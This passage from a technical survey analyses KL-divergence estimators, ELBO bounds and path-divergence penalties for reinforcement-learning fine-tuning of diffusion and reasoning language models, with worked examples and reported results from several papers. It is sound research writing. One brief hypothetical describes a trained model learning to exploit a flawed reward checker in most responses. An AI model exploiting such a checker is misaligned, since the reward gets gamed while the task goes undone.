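Using k3 in the reward can move the model away from the reference. The resulting gradient is ∇KL(π, π_ref) − ∇KL(π_ref, π), and the two terms nearly cancel when the models are close. If the model in the example writes A 99% of the time, the correct gradient is +0.024, which moves it back towards 90%, but k3 in the reward gives −0.066, which moves it further away. This happens because B is already too rare, so k3 is large for B, and penalizing B makes it rarer still.

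#### Results from autoregressive models

Shah and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems, trying k1 and k3 in both the reward and the loss. Putting k1 in the loss made several runs unstable, and putting k3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at all four values of β that they tried. The other two combinations were stable. Of these, k1 in the reward gave the more accurate models, though accuracy does not measure drift. For Qwen at β = 0.05, its accuracy was higher than with k3 in the loss by a relative average of 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training domain.

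Tang and Munos found little practical difference between k3 and the correct gradient while an 8-billion-parameter model stayed close to its reference. When they trained such a model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model, and the two were far apart at the start, k3 reduced the true divergence only slightly.

Putting k1 in the reward causes a different problem in GRPO, which divides each reward by the standard deviation of its group. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) show that adding a penalty before this division changes the objective, and they report that training collapsed when they did this. Shah and colleagues avoided the problem by using algorithms that don't divide by the standard deviation.

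In an autoregressive model, an early word affects the divergence of all later words, and a penalty computed separately for each word misses this effect. Yao and colleagues account for it by adding the later log-ratios to each word's penalty. A diffusion model trained on whole-sequence scores doesn't need this correction, because the objective treats the whole text as a single choice.

### The same estimators with ELBOs

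With ELBOs, the margin m = L_π(y) − L_ref(y) replaces d in all three formulas. In the two-letter model, the average values change as follows:

| Estimator | Exact likelihoods | ELBOs |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.62 | −1.31 |
| k2 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| k3 | 0.62 | 1.71 |

k3 loses its correct average because exp(L_ref − L_π) does not average to 1. Like k2, it also hides the warning that a negative average k1 gives, because both are positive whatever the sign of m.

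All three estimators can also underestimate the divergence at the same time. In the four-letter version of the example, the true divergence is 2.00 nats, but k1 averages 0.08, k2 0.04 and k3 0.09.

#### Why k1 in the loss widens the gap

With exact likelihoods, k1 in the loss only adds noise. With ELBOs, it has a systematic effect. Since L_π(y) = log π(y) − g_π(y), and the average of ∇log π(y) over the model's own texts is zero,

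E[∇k1] = E[∇L_π(y)] = −E[∇g_π(y)]

Gradient descent moves the parameters against this gradient, in the direction that increases the average gap on the model's own texts. Unlike probabilities, which must add up to 1, the values exp(L_π(y)) have no fixed sum, so they can all fall together, and using k1 in the loss pushes them down.

The two-letter model shows how strong this push is. Let s be half the difference between the log-probabilities of AA along the two filling orders. The gap is then log cosh(s), with slope tanh(s). The slope is zero when the orders agree, so there is no push on a network whose bound is tight. The slope is about 0.96 at s = 2 and stays close to 1 for larger s. A small disagreement therefore grows slowly at first and then steadily, and nothing in k1 stops it.

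k2 and k3 behave differently because the strength and direction of their push depend on m. The table shows the derivative of each estimator with respect to L_π(y). A positive number means that descent lowers the trained model's ELBO on that text:

| Estimator | Derivative | At m = 5 | At m = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| k2 | m | 5 | −5 |
| k3 | 1 − exp(−m) | 0.99 | −147 |

When the trained model's ELBO falls below the reference model's, k2 pushes it back up, which keeps the measured divergence from becoming ever more negative. k3 also pushes it back up, but with a force that grows exponentially as the gap widens.

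k2 is therefore the safest choice in the loss, but it does not restore the guarantee. It draws L_π(y) towards L_ref(y), and when they are equal, log π(y) still exceeds log π_ref(y) by the difference between the two gaps. A developer who trains with k2 should also log the average of k1, whose sign can reveal that the gap has grown.

Moving k1 to the reward makes little difference here. The policy gradient needs ∇log π(y), which is unavailable, so the code uses ∇L_π(y) instead. The penalty's gradient on each text is then m · ∇L_π(y), which is also the gradient of k2 in the loss. However, the usual subtraction of the group's average reward changes the expected gradient, because a constant times ∇L_π(y) doesn't average to zero. With exact likelihoods, the subtraction has no effect on average because a constant times ∇log π(y) does average to zero.

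### Noise from random maskings

These results assume that the code knows each ELBO exactly. In practice, it estimates m from a few random maskings, and the estimate has some standard deviation σ around the true margin. This noise averages out in k1, but not in the other two:

- k2 rises by σ²/2 on average. At σ = 3, two identical ELBOs give a reading of 4.5.
- The exponential in k3 is multiplied by exp(σ²/2) on average if the noise is normally distributed. This factor is 1.6 at σ = 1 and about 90 at σ = 3.

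At σ = 3, k3 averages 89 for a text on which the two ELBOs are equal. About one estimate in 740 contributes half of the exponential's average, so the logged values would stay small for long stretches, with occasional enormous spikes.

The noise affects the gradient of k2 as well. If the code uses the same maskings for m and for its gradient, the expected gradient is

m · ∇L_π(y) + ½ · ∇σ²

The second term favours networks whose estimated margin varies little from one masking to the next. That may be harmless, but it is not part of the KL divergence. Using half the product of two estimates of m from independent maskings removes the bias, since it averages m²/2. The code can compute the gradient by estimating m from one set of maskings and ∇L_π(y) from the other.

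### The estimators on Sudoku

Ou and colleagues also compared k1, k2 and k3 in the loss, using whole-sequence ELBOs for LLaDA-8B on Sudoku. The number of maskings and updates was the same as before:

| Estimator | Reward | Logged KL estimate | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | some progress, violent swings, then collapse to zero | fell far below zero | grew uncontrollably |
| k2 | steady rise to the highest level | smooth | stable |
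| k3 | stuck at a low level | rare, extreme spikes | rare, extreme spikes |

The k1 run is the one that collapsed, as described earlier, and Ou and colleagues attribute the collapse to the zero gradient. That explanation fits exact likelihoods and freshly written texts. With ELBOs, however, k1 widens the gap, which would drive the reading below zero even if the model's output hardly changed.

Reused texts, which can make the reading negative without any gap, also change the gradient. If the texts come from an older version of the model, μ, the expected gradient of k1 in the loss is, even with exact likelihoods,

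E_μ[∇log π(y)] = −∇KL(μ, π)

Descending it moves the model away from μ, which lowers the reading further. The confidence-based sampler has the same effect from the first update.

Two more runs could distinguish between these explanations. The first would have no penalty, and it should collapse in much the same way if a zero gradient is the whole explanation. The second would use k1, sample in random order with unmodified probabilities, and make one update per batch, which would remove the effect of μ. If its KL estimate still fell steadily below zero, the gap would be the cause.

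Ou and colleagues blame k3's problems on its exponential, which magnifies instability in the ELBO estimates, and add that k3's gradient is that of the swapped divergence. The noise calculation predicts the spikes in the log. The exact form of k3 is uncertain because the paper's main text and appendix give different formulas. The appendix inverts the ratio, which would push the trained model's ELBO down on every text, whatever the sign of m.

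k2's success is good evidence that it keeps training stable. It isn't evidence of small drift. In a detailed log of ESPO's Sudoku training, which used k2, the reward jumped at around step 2,500 and the measured divergence surged at the same time. Ou and colleagues interpret this as a decisive move away from the reference model after it had discovered the rules of the puzzle.

k2 has another advantage when a run reuses texts. Tang and Munos point out that, for texts from a different model, a squared log-ratio is the only penalty of this kind that leaves the optimal policy unchanged. This result also assumes exact likelihoods.

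### Reducing the noise

#### Shared masks

Ou and colleagues hide the same positions for both models. This makes the difference between the two models' estimates less noisy, because a masking that happens to be hard lowers both. If each estimate has a standard deviation of 20 nats, the difference has a standard deviation of 28 nats when the estimates are independent, but only 2.8 nats when shared masks give them a correlation of 0.99.

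At the start of training the two networks are identical, so the noise in the difference is exactly zero. The noise grows as the networks diverge and the correlation falls, so k2 and k3 become less reliable just when the model has moved far enough for the penalty to matter.

The preference-training method behind LLaDA 1.5 introduced this kind of sharing. According to the summary in *d-TreeRPO* (2025), the method also spreads a fixed number of passes over as many masking levels as possible, instead of drawing several maskings at each level.

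#### Coupled sampling

Coupled sampling pairs each masking with its complement, which hides the words that the first one shows. Every word then contributes to the estimate once per pair. Ou and colleagues adapt this idea from coupled-GRPO to the form of the ELBO that counts hidden words. With N words, they draw the number of hidden words l uniformly from 0 to N, weight the sum of log-probabilities by (N + 1)/l, and average the two maskings. A masking that hides nothing counts as zero. The expected value of the estimate is still the ELBO, but each sample takes two passes instead of one.

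#### Fixed masking levels

Rojas and colleagues found, using 1,000 web texts, that most of the noise came from the random choice of the masking level, and much less from the choice of which words to hide at that level. The average loss also changes smoothly with the level. They therefore choose the levels by Gaussian quadrature, a standard rule for approximating the area under a curve from a few well-chosen points, instead of at random. They draw one random masking at each of these levels.

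In their tests, two or three points gave most of the improvement. They also trained four models on Countdown with the same settings but different ELBO estimators. Three fixed levels gave better accuracy than a plain random estimate that used more passes. Training with three levels was moderately slower, completing 3,500 steps in six hours against 4,500 for d1, which uses a single pass.

The three-point rule introduces a small systematic error, since the average of the estimate is no longer exactly the ELBO. For a text of N words, the curve is a polynomial of degree N − 1, and the rule is exact only up to degree 5, so the error is absent for texts of up to six words. On longer texts, the estimate could lie above the ELBO and is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on average. Using the same levels for both models should cancel part of the error in the difference between their estimates.

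#### More maskings, or fewer open positions

Averaging over M independent maskings divides σ² by M, so reducing σ from 3 to 1 takes nine times as many maskings. Training time grows more slowly than the number of maskings, because much of it is spent generating the texts. When Ou and colleagues went from one masking sample to four on a coding task, 100 training steps took 9.1 hours instead of 5.6. On Sudoku, the model learned clearly faster with two or four samples than with one, but on Countdown the number made little difference.

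*Efficient and Stable Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the noise in the ELBO difference sets upper bounds on the bias and variance of the GRPO loss, provided the difference stays within a fixed range. To reduce this noise, the paper's method copies about 5% of each response from an earlier one and lets the model fill in the rest, which leaves fewer positions to score. But a divergence computed this way describes how the model completes partly written responses, and it can differ from the divergence for responses the model writes by itself.

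None of these methods closes the bound gap.

### Dividing by length

ELBO differences grow roughly in proportion to text length, and probability ratios grow exponentially with those differences. Ou and colleagues found their method unusable until they divided the log-ratio in the reward part by the number of tokens. For a text of 256 tokens, an ELBO difference of 10 nats gives a ratio of about 22,000 without the division and 1.04 with it.

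The division also changes what β means. With a penalty of β per nat and rewards between 0 and 1, a β of 0.1 limits the measured divergence to 10 nats. What happens for texts of N = 256 tokens depends on which part of the objective the code divides:

| What the code divides by N | Effective price per nat | At β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | β | 0.1 |
| The penalty | β/N | 0.0004 |
| The margin m, before squaring it in k2 | β/N² | 0.0000015 |
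| The reward part only | β · N | 25.6 |

If the code divides only the penalty, the limit rises from 10 nats to 2,560. If it divides only the reward part, the same β keeps the model almost unchanged. The published formulas for ESPO and GDPO divide only the reward part, so they need a far smaller β than an undivided objective to have the same effect. A β copied from one implementation to another can therefore be wrong by a factor of several hundred.

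GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation also changes the penalty's strength relative to the reward, by an amount that varies by prompt. With pass-or-fail rewards, the standard deviation is 0.5 for a prompt the model solves half the time and about 0.1 for one it solves once in a hundred attempts. A penalty outside the division is therefore five times weaker, relative to the reward, on the harder prompt. ESPO and GDPO both omit this division.

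When responses differ in length, dividing each log-ratio by the length of its own text produces an average that is no longer a KL divergence and can be negative even with exact likelihoods. For example, suppose the earlier model writes A and B equally often, the reference model writes A 90% of the time, and A is one token long while B is 100. The true divergence is 0.51 nats, but the average of the divided log-ratios is −0.29. Such a penalty gives departures in long texts very little weight, so the model can drift almost unpenalized by changing what it writes in its longest responses. Dividing every log-ratio by the same constant, such as the maximum response length, avoids this distortion and only rescales β, which can then be corrected.

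## Keeping the bound tight during training

Reducing the noise in an ELBO estimate does not change the gap between the bound and the likelihood, and reinforcement learning can widen that gap during training. Two methods for masked diffusion models address this. SPG uses an upper bound as well as the lower one, and DiPOD keeps retraining the model on its own recent texts so that the lower bound stays close to the likelihood. Both were designed to increase rewards, and neither penalises distance from the original model.

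### Why reinforcement learning loosens the bound

Pretraining maximises the average ELBO on real text. The most this average can reach is minus the entropy of the text, and a model falls short of that maximum by exactly

KL(data, π) + E_data[g_π(y)]

Neither term can be negative, so a model near the maximum has both accurate likelihoods and a tight bound. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026) use this in *A Variational Lens to RL in Diffusion Models* to explain why ELBO-based reinforcement learning often works at first, because the ELBO is a good substitute for the likelihood near the pretrained model. The bound is only relatively tight, though, since pretraining left MDLM with a gap of about 20 nats on 128 tokens.

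Reinforcement learning gives each response an advantage, usually its reward minus the average reward of responses to the same prompt. The true policy gradient multiplies the advantage by ∇log π(y). FPO (McAllister et al., 2025) multiplies it by ∇L_π(y) instead and adds a clipping rule.

Substituting the ELBO for the log-likelihood is fairly safe when a response has a positive advantage. The log-likelihood is never below the ELBO, so raising the ELBO far enough must also raise the likelihood. When the advantage is negative, lowering the ELBO may not lower the likelihood. Suppose a two-word text has a probability of 0.25 whichever word is filled in first, and training changes this to 0.49 for one order and 0.01 for the other. The average is still 0.25, so a sampler that picks the order at random produces the text as often as before. But the ELBO has fallen from −1.39 to −2.66, as if the text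 had become 3.6 times less likely.

Gradient descent tends to produce this kind of change. The ELBO weights both orders equally, but the logarithm of a small probability is more sensitive to changes in the network's output than that of a large one. The updates therefore mostly affect the order that was already unlikely and hardly change the order that actually produces the text.

### Double drift

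Jiang and colleagues call the consequence double drift. The ELBO first drifts away from the log-likelihood, and the gradient then drifts away from the true policy gradient, because

∇L_π(y) = ∇log π(y) − ∇g_π(y)

The gap between the likelihood and its bound is at its minimum when it is zero. If the gap varies smoothly with the parameters, its gradient is then zero, so the likelihood and the bound have the same gradient. Once the gap is above zero, part of each update changes the gap.

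The first drift appeared in a model of two-letter texts, which is small enough to compute the gap exactly. The model has six adjustable predictions, which all agree between orders at the start. The reward is 1 for AB and BB, 0.8 for AA and 0.7 for BA. Over 1,500 updates, the gap grew substantially with FPO. It grew less with SPG but was still substantial. Adding DiPOD with a weight of 0.2 limited the gap for both methods.

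The experiment used exact gradients, so noise from random maskings can't have caused the gap to grow. The reward didn't require this growth either, because a model that always puts B in position 2, in whatever order it fills the text, earns the full reward with no gap. Unlike the experiment's six independent numbers, a large network's predictions all come from the same weights, so they may not become inconsistent across filling orders as easily.

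### An upper bound for badly rewarded texts

SPG uses the ELBO only for responses with a positive advantage. For those with a negative advantage, it lowers an upper bound on the log-likelihood. If that upper bound is valid, neither substitution can raise the training objective, so SPG would maximise a lower bound on the true objective.

The two-letter model from the earlier sections shows what this does to the gradient. The table gives the derivative of three scores of AA with respect to each prediction's logit, the raw network output that sets the probability. SPG's formula here uses the power s = 1.5:

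| Prediction | Probability | log π | ELBO | SPG's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A in position 1, text empty | 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| A in position 2, A already in position 1 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| A in position 2, text empty | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.495 | 0.001 |
| A in position 1, A already in position 2 | 0.50 | 0.003 | 0.250 | 0.132 |

Filling position 1 first produces 99.5% of the AAs. The two predictions used in this order receive only about 1% of the ELBO's push, compared with 12% for SPG's formula and 72% for the true log-likelihood. SPG also pushes the rarely used order less than a fifth as hard as the ELBO does. This is consistent with the two-letter experiment, where SPG slowed the growth of the gap but didn't stop it.

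Wang and colleagues tested four treatments of negative-advantage responses on LLaDA-8B. The figures are average accuracies over three response lengths:

| Treatment of negative-advantage responses | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 45.5% | 68.8% |
| Lower the ELBO | 67.1% | 82.4% |
| Lower SPG's formula | 69.3% | 86.1% |
| Lower an equal mixture of the two | 69.9% | 90.0% |

Most of the benefit comes from using these responses at all, and the upper bound adds a few points. The mixture helps because the upper bound is harder to estimate from a few maskings. The choice of maskings mattered more on Countdown. The version without the mixture scored 45.4% when words were hidden at random across the whole response, and 69.3% when the maskings imitated the sampler, which finishes one block of the response before starting the next.

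#### Gradients without a certificate

SPG's formula can't give an upper limit on the true divergence. It is not a valid upper bound at low powers without the constant that SPG leaves out, and the published runs use powers between 1 and 2 on texts of 256 tokens.

The shortened formula is not a bound, and putting the constant back gives a bound that is true but too loose to be useful. For N tokens and T equal masking steps, the expression in the theorem comes to (N²/s) · log T, which is about 212,000 nats with 256 tokens, 128 steps and s = 1.5. It grows without limit as the steps become finer, and the training formula assumes infinitely fine steps.

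The size of the constant also weakens the theoretical argument for SPG, because lowering a bound that is 212,000 nats too high does not guarantee that the likelihood falls. The case for the method depends on the direction of its gradient and on its results.

The runs also used only two maskings per text. SPG's formula gives more weight to the maskings in which a word has a high probability, but it can only do this if the word is hidden in at least two of them. A word hidden in only one gets full weight whatever its probability.

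SPG has no KL term. Wang and colleagues say one could add an ELBO-based penalty, as other methods do, but that it is unclear how to do this correctly when the likelihood is intractable. A developer who wants an upper bound on drift would have to compute it separately, for example from the recorded generation paths.

### Retraining the model on its own texts

DiPOD tries to keep the gap small throughout training. In its full form, it repeats four steps:

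1. Freeze a copy of the current model and generate texts with it.
2. Train the model to maximise the average ELBO on those texts.
3. Make one or more policy-gradient updates, using the gradient from FPO or SPG.
4. Replace the frozen copy with the updated model.

The second step, self-distillation, works for the same reason as pretraining. The average ELBO falls short of its maximum by the KL divergence from the frozen copy to the model plus the average gap on the copy's texts. If training gets within ε nats of the maximum, their sum is at most ε. In the ideal case, the model's outputs stay the same and the gap disappears.

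#### The theorem and its assumptions

The theorem concerns this full version and rests on four assumptions:

- The expected reward varies smoothly with the parameters.
- The error in the policy gradient is at most a constant times the square root of the average gap.
- The network can represent its current output distribution with no gap.
- Each self-distillation step gets within ε of the highest possible average ELBO.

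With a small enough learning rate, each policy update then raises the expected reward unless the true gradient is no larger than a constant times √ε. If training converges to a model that self-distillation leaves unchanged, that model's average gap on its own texts is at most ε.

Jiang and colleagues derive the second assumption for FPO from bounded advantages and a smooth gap. For SPG, they also need the upper bound's error to shrink along with the ELBO's gap. The guaranteed improvement is measured from the self-distilled model, and self-distillation can itself lower the reward if it changes the outputs.

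The third assumption holds for a network of unlimited capacity, but it can fail for real networks. If ε is as large as MDLM's gap after pretraining, the theorem guarantees very little.

#### The added term

Running self-distillation to convergence before every update would take a lot of compute, so the practical version adds κ · ∇L_π(y) to the update for every text the model has just generated, with κ = 0.05 in most of the language experiments.

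For FPO, this is the same as adding 0.05 to every advantage. On fresh texts, it reduces the gap on average, whereas a k1 term in the loss widens it. A DiPOD term with κ = β exactly cancels the average effect of a k1 term with coefficient β.

Shifting the rewards by a large amount lowers accuracy. Wang and colleagues shifted them until no response had a negative advantage, so that they could use the ELBO for every response. With this shift, average accuracy on Countdown was 25.4% for a plain policy gradient and 31.6% for GRPO, compared with 69.9% for SPG.

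The claim that the term only reduces the gap holds only if the texts come from the random-order sampler. The settings that DiPOD took from SPG use a confidence-based sampler, a temperature below 1 (which makes likely words even more likely) and four updates per batch. With these settings, the term also trains the model to imitate the confidence-based sampler's output. It can therefore change the model's outputs even when every response earns the same reward.

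### Results on LLaDA-8B

Jiang and colleagues added the term to FPO and SPG and trained LLaDA-8B on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH500, and on the two puzzles. The accuracies below are for responses of 256 tokens and prompts without solved examples:

| Method | GSM8K | MATH500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO | 81.50% | 36.60% | 12.50% | 6.88% |
| FPO with DiPOD | 83.24% | 37.00% | 75.39% | 25.78% |
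| SPG | 84.23% | 37.80% | 51.95% | 25.12% |
| SPG with DiPOD | 84.91% | 40.00% | 80.08% | 97.56% |

The gains are small in mathematics and very large on the puzzles. Jiang and colleagues warn that results can differ substantially between random seeds, so they used the seeds from SPG's code throughout. Using the same seeds makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show how often other seeds would give the same result. Sudoku runs tend to settle near 25%, 40% or 100%, so the rise from 25.12% to 97.56% may reflect a single run that reached the top level.

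Results at other response lengths give more reason for caution. On Countdown, SPG with DiPOD scored 44.53% at 128 tokens and 55.47% at 512, while SPG alone scored 68.80% and 70.30%. SPG with DiPOD also did worse than SPG alone on Sudoku at both lengths. Performance also depends heavily on the weight κ. Countdown accuracy at 256 tokens was 55.47% with κ = 0.03, 80.08% with 0.05 and 52.73% with 0.07. The runs at 0.055 and 0.06 also scored above 70%, so the peak is probably not just one lucky run, but it is narrow.

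The SPG baseline is also low. Wang and colleagues reported 70.7% for SPG on Countdown at 256 tokens, and DiPOD's gain over that figure is 9 points instead of 28. SPG alone reached 82.0% with four maskings per text instead of two.

These experiments did not measure the gap on LLaDA-8B, so it is unproven that DiPOD helped by tightening the bound. Jiang and colleagues argue that a diffusion model needs a tight ELBO for users to freely choose the filling order and the number of steps. By that reasoning, a model whose bound had become much looser should perform worse when it fills positions in random order.

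Wang and colleagues' tests of SPG without DiPOD show no unusual loss of accuracy. With random filling across the whole response, the SPG-trained model's average accuracy over four tasks fell from 73.2% to 55.7%. The untrained model's fell from 38.5% to 27.7%, a slightly larger proportional drop. This is only weak evidence of a small gap, because two filling orders can make different texts likely even when both texts are correct.

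### Sampling noise as a rival explanation

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DARE*, offer a different account of why ELBO-based training is fragile. They built a common codebase for training diffusion language models and used it to compare existing methods, with the KL penalty off by default. LLaDA-8B scored 16.8% on Countdown before training, 10.1% after training with SPG, 10.0% with BGPO, another ELBO-based method, and 77.9% with Coupled-GRPO. Training Dream-7B with SPG also lowered its score on the programming test HumanEval, from 57.9% to 17.7%.

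Yang and colleagues attribute the collapses to noisy ELBO estimates from too few maskings. They did not test this by varying the number of maskings, and they did not measure the gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood.

Their own results fit the explanation poorly. They used 16 maskings for methods that estimate likelihoods by random sampling, but they describe coupled-GRPO, the best method on Countdown, as equivalent to using two. The one-step method d1, which needs only one masking, fell to 10.7%. Wang and colleagues had also trained SPG successfully on Countdown with two maskings, so other differences in code or settings probably matter.

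Noise clearly has some effect, however. Going from two maskings to four raised SPG's average on Countdown from 69.9% to 81.8% and reduced the size of its gradients, although accuracy on MATH500 fell from 38.4% to 37.6%. The gap can grow without any noise, as it did in the two-letter experiment, but the Countdown result shows that noise can also hold back a real run. The growing gap and the noise may both contribute to a collapse.

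A developer could tell these causes apart by repeating an unstable run with 2, 4 and 16 maskings and tracking the minimum gap, L₆₄ − L₁, on short answers. If the collapse disappears with more maskings while the minimum gap stays flat, noise is the likely cause. If the minimum gap grows before the collapse in every run, more maskings will not solve the problem.

### A tight bound does not anchor the model

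The "reference" in DiPOD is the latest copy of the model being trained, not the model that training started from. Self-distillation limits how far the model moves from this copy, but the policy updates then move the model again before the next copy replaces it, and nothing pulls the model back to where it started.

A model can have a tight bound and still be far from the original. Suppose it writes the letter A in all 256 positions, whatever order it fills them in, while the original model chose between A and B with equal probability at each position. The bound is tight, but the true divergence is 177 nats.

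Jiang and colleagues measured reward and accuracy, and they also measured the gap in the two-letter model. They did not report the trained model's divergence from the original LLaDA-8B, so the higher scores don't show whether DiPOD increased or reduced drift.

DiPOD could still make a KL penalty more trustworthy. Since the reference model's gap is never negative, the gap identity gives

KL(π, π_ref) ≤ measured divergence + E[g_π(y)]

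A penalty toward the frozen original model limits the measured divergence, and DiPOD limits the gap between the trained model's log-likelihood and its bound. The drift is at most the sum of the two, so with a measured divergence of 2 nats and an average gap of at most 1 nat, it is at most 3 nats. If training uses only one of these terms, the quantity the other would limit can still grow.

The two terms combine neatly if the penalty uses k2 in the loss. Writing m for the ELBO margin L_π(y) − L_ref(y), the combined loss has the same gradient as

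(β/2) · (m − κ/β)²

With β = 0.1 and κ = 0.05, training pulls the model's ELBO toward a level 0.5 nats above the reference model's. With β = 0.001 and the same κ, that level is 50 nats above the reference. On texts from a confidence-based sampler, the pull toward the model's own recent output would outweigh the penalty until the gap reached 50 nats. A developer who copies κ = 0.05 into a run with a weak penalty could therefore lose most of the anchoring to the reference model.

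The DiPOD, SPG and DARE experiments do not test this combination. A developer who tries it would have to measure the gap, because the ε in DiPOD's theorem is an assumption about how well self-distillation works and is not recorded during training.

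## Penalising the steps of generation instead of the finished text

The probability that a diffusion model gives to a finished text is intractable, but the probability of each generation step can be computed because the network outputs an exact probability for each possible token in each masked position. A developer can therefore compare the trained model with the reference model step by step and add up the differences. The total is the path divergence, which is the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over generation paths. It can overstate drift but never understates it, as long as it includes every choice the sampler makes.

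### Why the path divergence is a ceiling

Write z for the path and y for the finished text, as before. Since π(z, y) = π(y) · π(z | y), the logarithm of the ratio between the two models splits in two:

path divergence = E[log π(z, y) − log π_ref(z, y)]

= KL(π, π_ref) + E[log π(z | y) − log π_ref(z | y)]

For each text y, the last term averages to a KL divergence between the two models' distributions over ways of reaching y. This divergence is never negative, so the path divergence is never below the divergence between finished texts. The excess measures how much the two models differ in how they reach the same text.

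The same rule splits the path divergence into steps:

path divergence = Σ E[KL between the two models' next steps, given the current partly masked text]

The average runs over the partly masked texts that the trained model passes through while generating.

In the two-token model, the trained model's first letter has probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, against 1/2 and 1/2 in the reference model, which gives a divergence of 0.637 nats. The second letter adds another 0.637 nats in the 99% of cases where the first was the likely one, and nothing otherwise. The path divergence is therefore 1.27 nats, compared with a true divergence of 0.62 and an ELBO difference of −1.31. The path divergence exceeds the true one by 0.65 nats because the trained model reaches nearly every AA by filling position 1 first, while the reference model uses both orders equally.

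This looseness moderately weakens the rare-behaviour bound. A path divergence of 1.27 nats limits a one-in-a-million behaviour to 12% of responses, whereas the true divergence would limit it to 6%. Scoring each text along seven extra random orders gave a tighter upper bound of 0.68 nats on the true divergence, but long texts would need far too many orders.

Penalising the path divergence also restores the limit on drift that a fixed β sets with exact likelihoods, because the path divergence starts at zero and is never below the true divergence. For rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is again 10 nats.

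The partly masked texts must come from real generation paths. Training code usually makes them by masking finished texts at random, and a sum over those can fall below the true divergence. Suppose a sampler fills two positions and is equally likely to start with either. If it starts with position 1, it always writes A there. If it starts with position 2, the finished text is always BB. The two models differ only in the step after the opening A, where the trained model always adds another A but the reference model does so once in a hundred times. Half of the trained model's generations pass through this step, so the true divergence is half of log 100, or 2.30 nats. Masking one random letter in its finished texts recreates this step only a quarter of the time, so the sum is 1.15 nats.

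### DPOK and its missing term

In *DPOK*, Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) applied this inequality to fine-tuning diffusion models. They wanted to keep a text-to-image model close to its pretrained version, but could not compute the probability of a finished image. Their lemma states that if both models start from the same Gaussian noise, the KL divergence between their final images is at most the sum of the divergences between the two models at each denoising step. Each step adds Gaussian noise of fixed size around a predicted mean, so its divergence is the squared distance between the two models' means, divided by twice the noise variance.

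One experiment tested the penalty on Stable Diffusion v1.5 with the prompt "A green colored rabbit". Without the penalty, the model could produce over-saturated colours and unnatural shapes, but with it the images scored well on both the reward and a separate measure of visual quality. The experiment used only this prompt to show that the penalty can preserve image quality, and it did not compare the bound with the true divergence.

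Fan and colleagues' published algorithm differentiates each step's divergence but leaves out one term of the gradient to save computation. That term is the effect of an early step on the later divergences, which arises because the early step determines which partly finished images the later steps start from.

Omitting this term can make exploitation much more common. Suppose the exploit of the earlier flawed checker, which appears in one of every million reference responses, takes two steps, each with a probability of one in a thousand. At β = 0.1, the full objective leads to the exploit in 2.2% of responses. Without the term, the training signal for the first step includes the reward from the second step but not the divergence the second step adds. The model then settles at an exploit rate of 89%, with a path divergence of 12.2 nats. The ceiling still holds, but training no longer keeps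 it low.

A developer can keep the term in two ways. Sanokowski and colleagues treat each denoising step as a separate decision and train a value function that includes the penalties of later steps. This lets them differentiate through one step at a time, which saves memory. On fresh samples, a developer can also compute k2 from the log-ratio of the whole path and put it in the loss, because path probabilities are exact.

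### The optimum under a path penalty

A looser penalty might be expected to give up more reward, but at the optimum it need not. The algebra for exact likelihoods works for paths too, and the best distribution over paths is

π*(z, y) = π_ref(z, y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The reward depends only on the finished text, so the optimum multiplies the probability of every path to a text y by the same factor, exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Adding up those paths gives π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, the same optimum as with an exact KL penalty. For any given text, the two models assign the same relative probabilities to the paths that lead to it, so the excess is zero.

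To reach this optimum, training must be able to change the model's probabilities at every step. Let V(x) be the average of exp(r/β) over the texts that the reference model would generate from the partly finished text x. The optimal model multiplies the reference probability of moving from x to x′ by V(x′)/V(x). A masked diffusion model always starts from the same fully masked text, so its starting distribution doesn't need to change.

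Image models start from random noise, and fine-tuning usually changes only the steps that follow, leaving the distribution of that noise alone. The optimum would also make noise that tends to lead to high-reward images more common. Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*, call this mismatch the initial value function bias and credit earlier work with identifying it.

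Suppose two starting noises are equally likely. The reference model produces image A 90% of the time from the first and 10% of the time from the second. If the reward multiplies A's odds by 9, the exact optimum produces A 90% of the time. If the two noises must stay equally likely, the model produces A 98.8% of the time from the first and 50% from the second, or 74% overall. The ceiling on drift still holds, but the model gains less reward than an exact penalty would allow. Anil and colleagues avoid the bias with GRAFT, which trains on selected samples from the reference model.

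Language models can have the same problem. In DiffusionGemma, the random starting tokens correspond to the noise. A random-order sampler has a milder version of the problem, because training cannot make the better filling orders more common. If the reference model is the one that gives "in Paris" a probability of 0.08 in one order and 0.02 in the other, and the phrase earns a reward of 1 at β = 0.5, the exact optimum produces the phrase 28% of the time, compared with 26% when both orders are fixed at equal probability. Samplers that fill several positions at once are restricted further, because they draw the tokens independently and the optimal step may require the tokens to depend on each other.

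### Reasoning as the hidden path

An autoregressive model that reasons before answering has a path too. The chain of thought c is the path and the answer a is the finished text, so the same inequality applies:

KL between answers ≤ KL between full responses

A developer who wants to limit drift in the answers can therefore use an ordinary KL penalty on the full response, without estimating the probability of any answer.

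The drawback is that the penalty also restrains the reasoning. If two methods lead to the same answer, and the reference model uses each half the time while the trained model always uses the first, the response divergence is 0.69 nats even though the answers have not changed.

Penalising only the reasoning removes the guarantee. The trained model could keep the reference model's distribution over reasoning chains but always write an answer that the reference model gives once in a million times. The divergence between chains would be zero, but the divergence between answers would be 13.8 nats.

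Tang and colleagues, in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, consider both penalties. They prove a lower bound on the log-probability of the correct answer when the reference model writes the reasoning and the trained model writes the answer. The bound is their training objective minus the reasoning penalty, with a coefficient of 1. In practice, though, they penalise the full response, with β = 0.001. They found that this helped prevent the output format from collapsing and limit drift when updates were noisy. Larger coefficients gave more reward for each nat of divergence, but the model moved less and improved less in the same number of steps.

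### The sampler that writes the text

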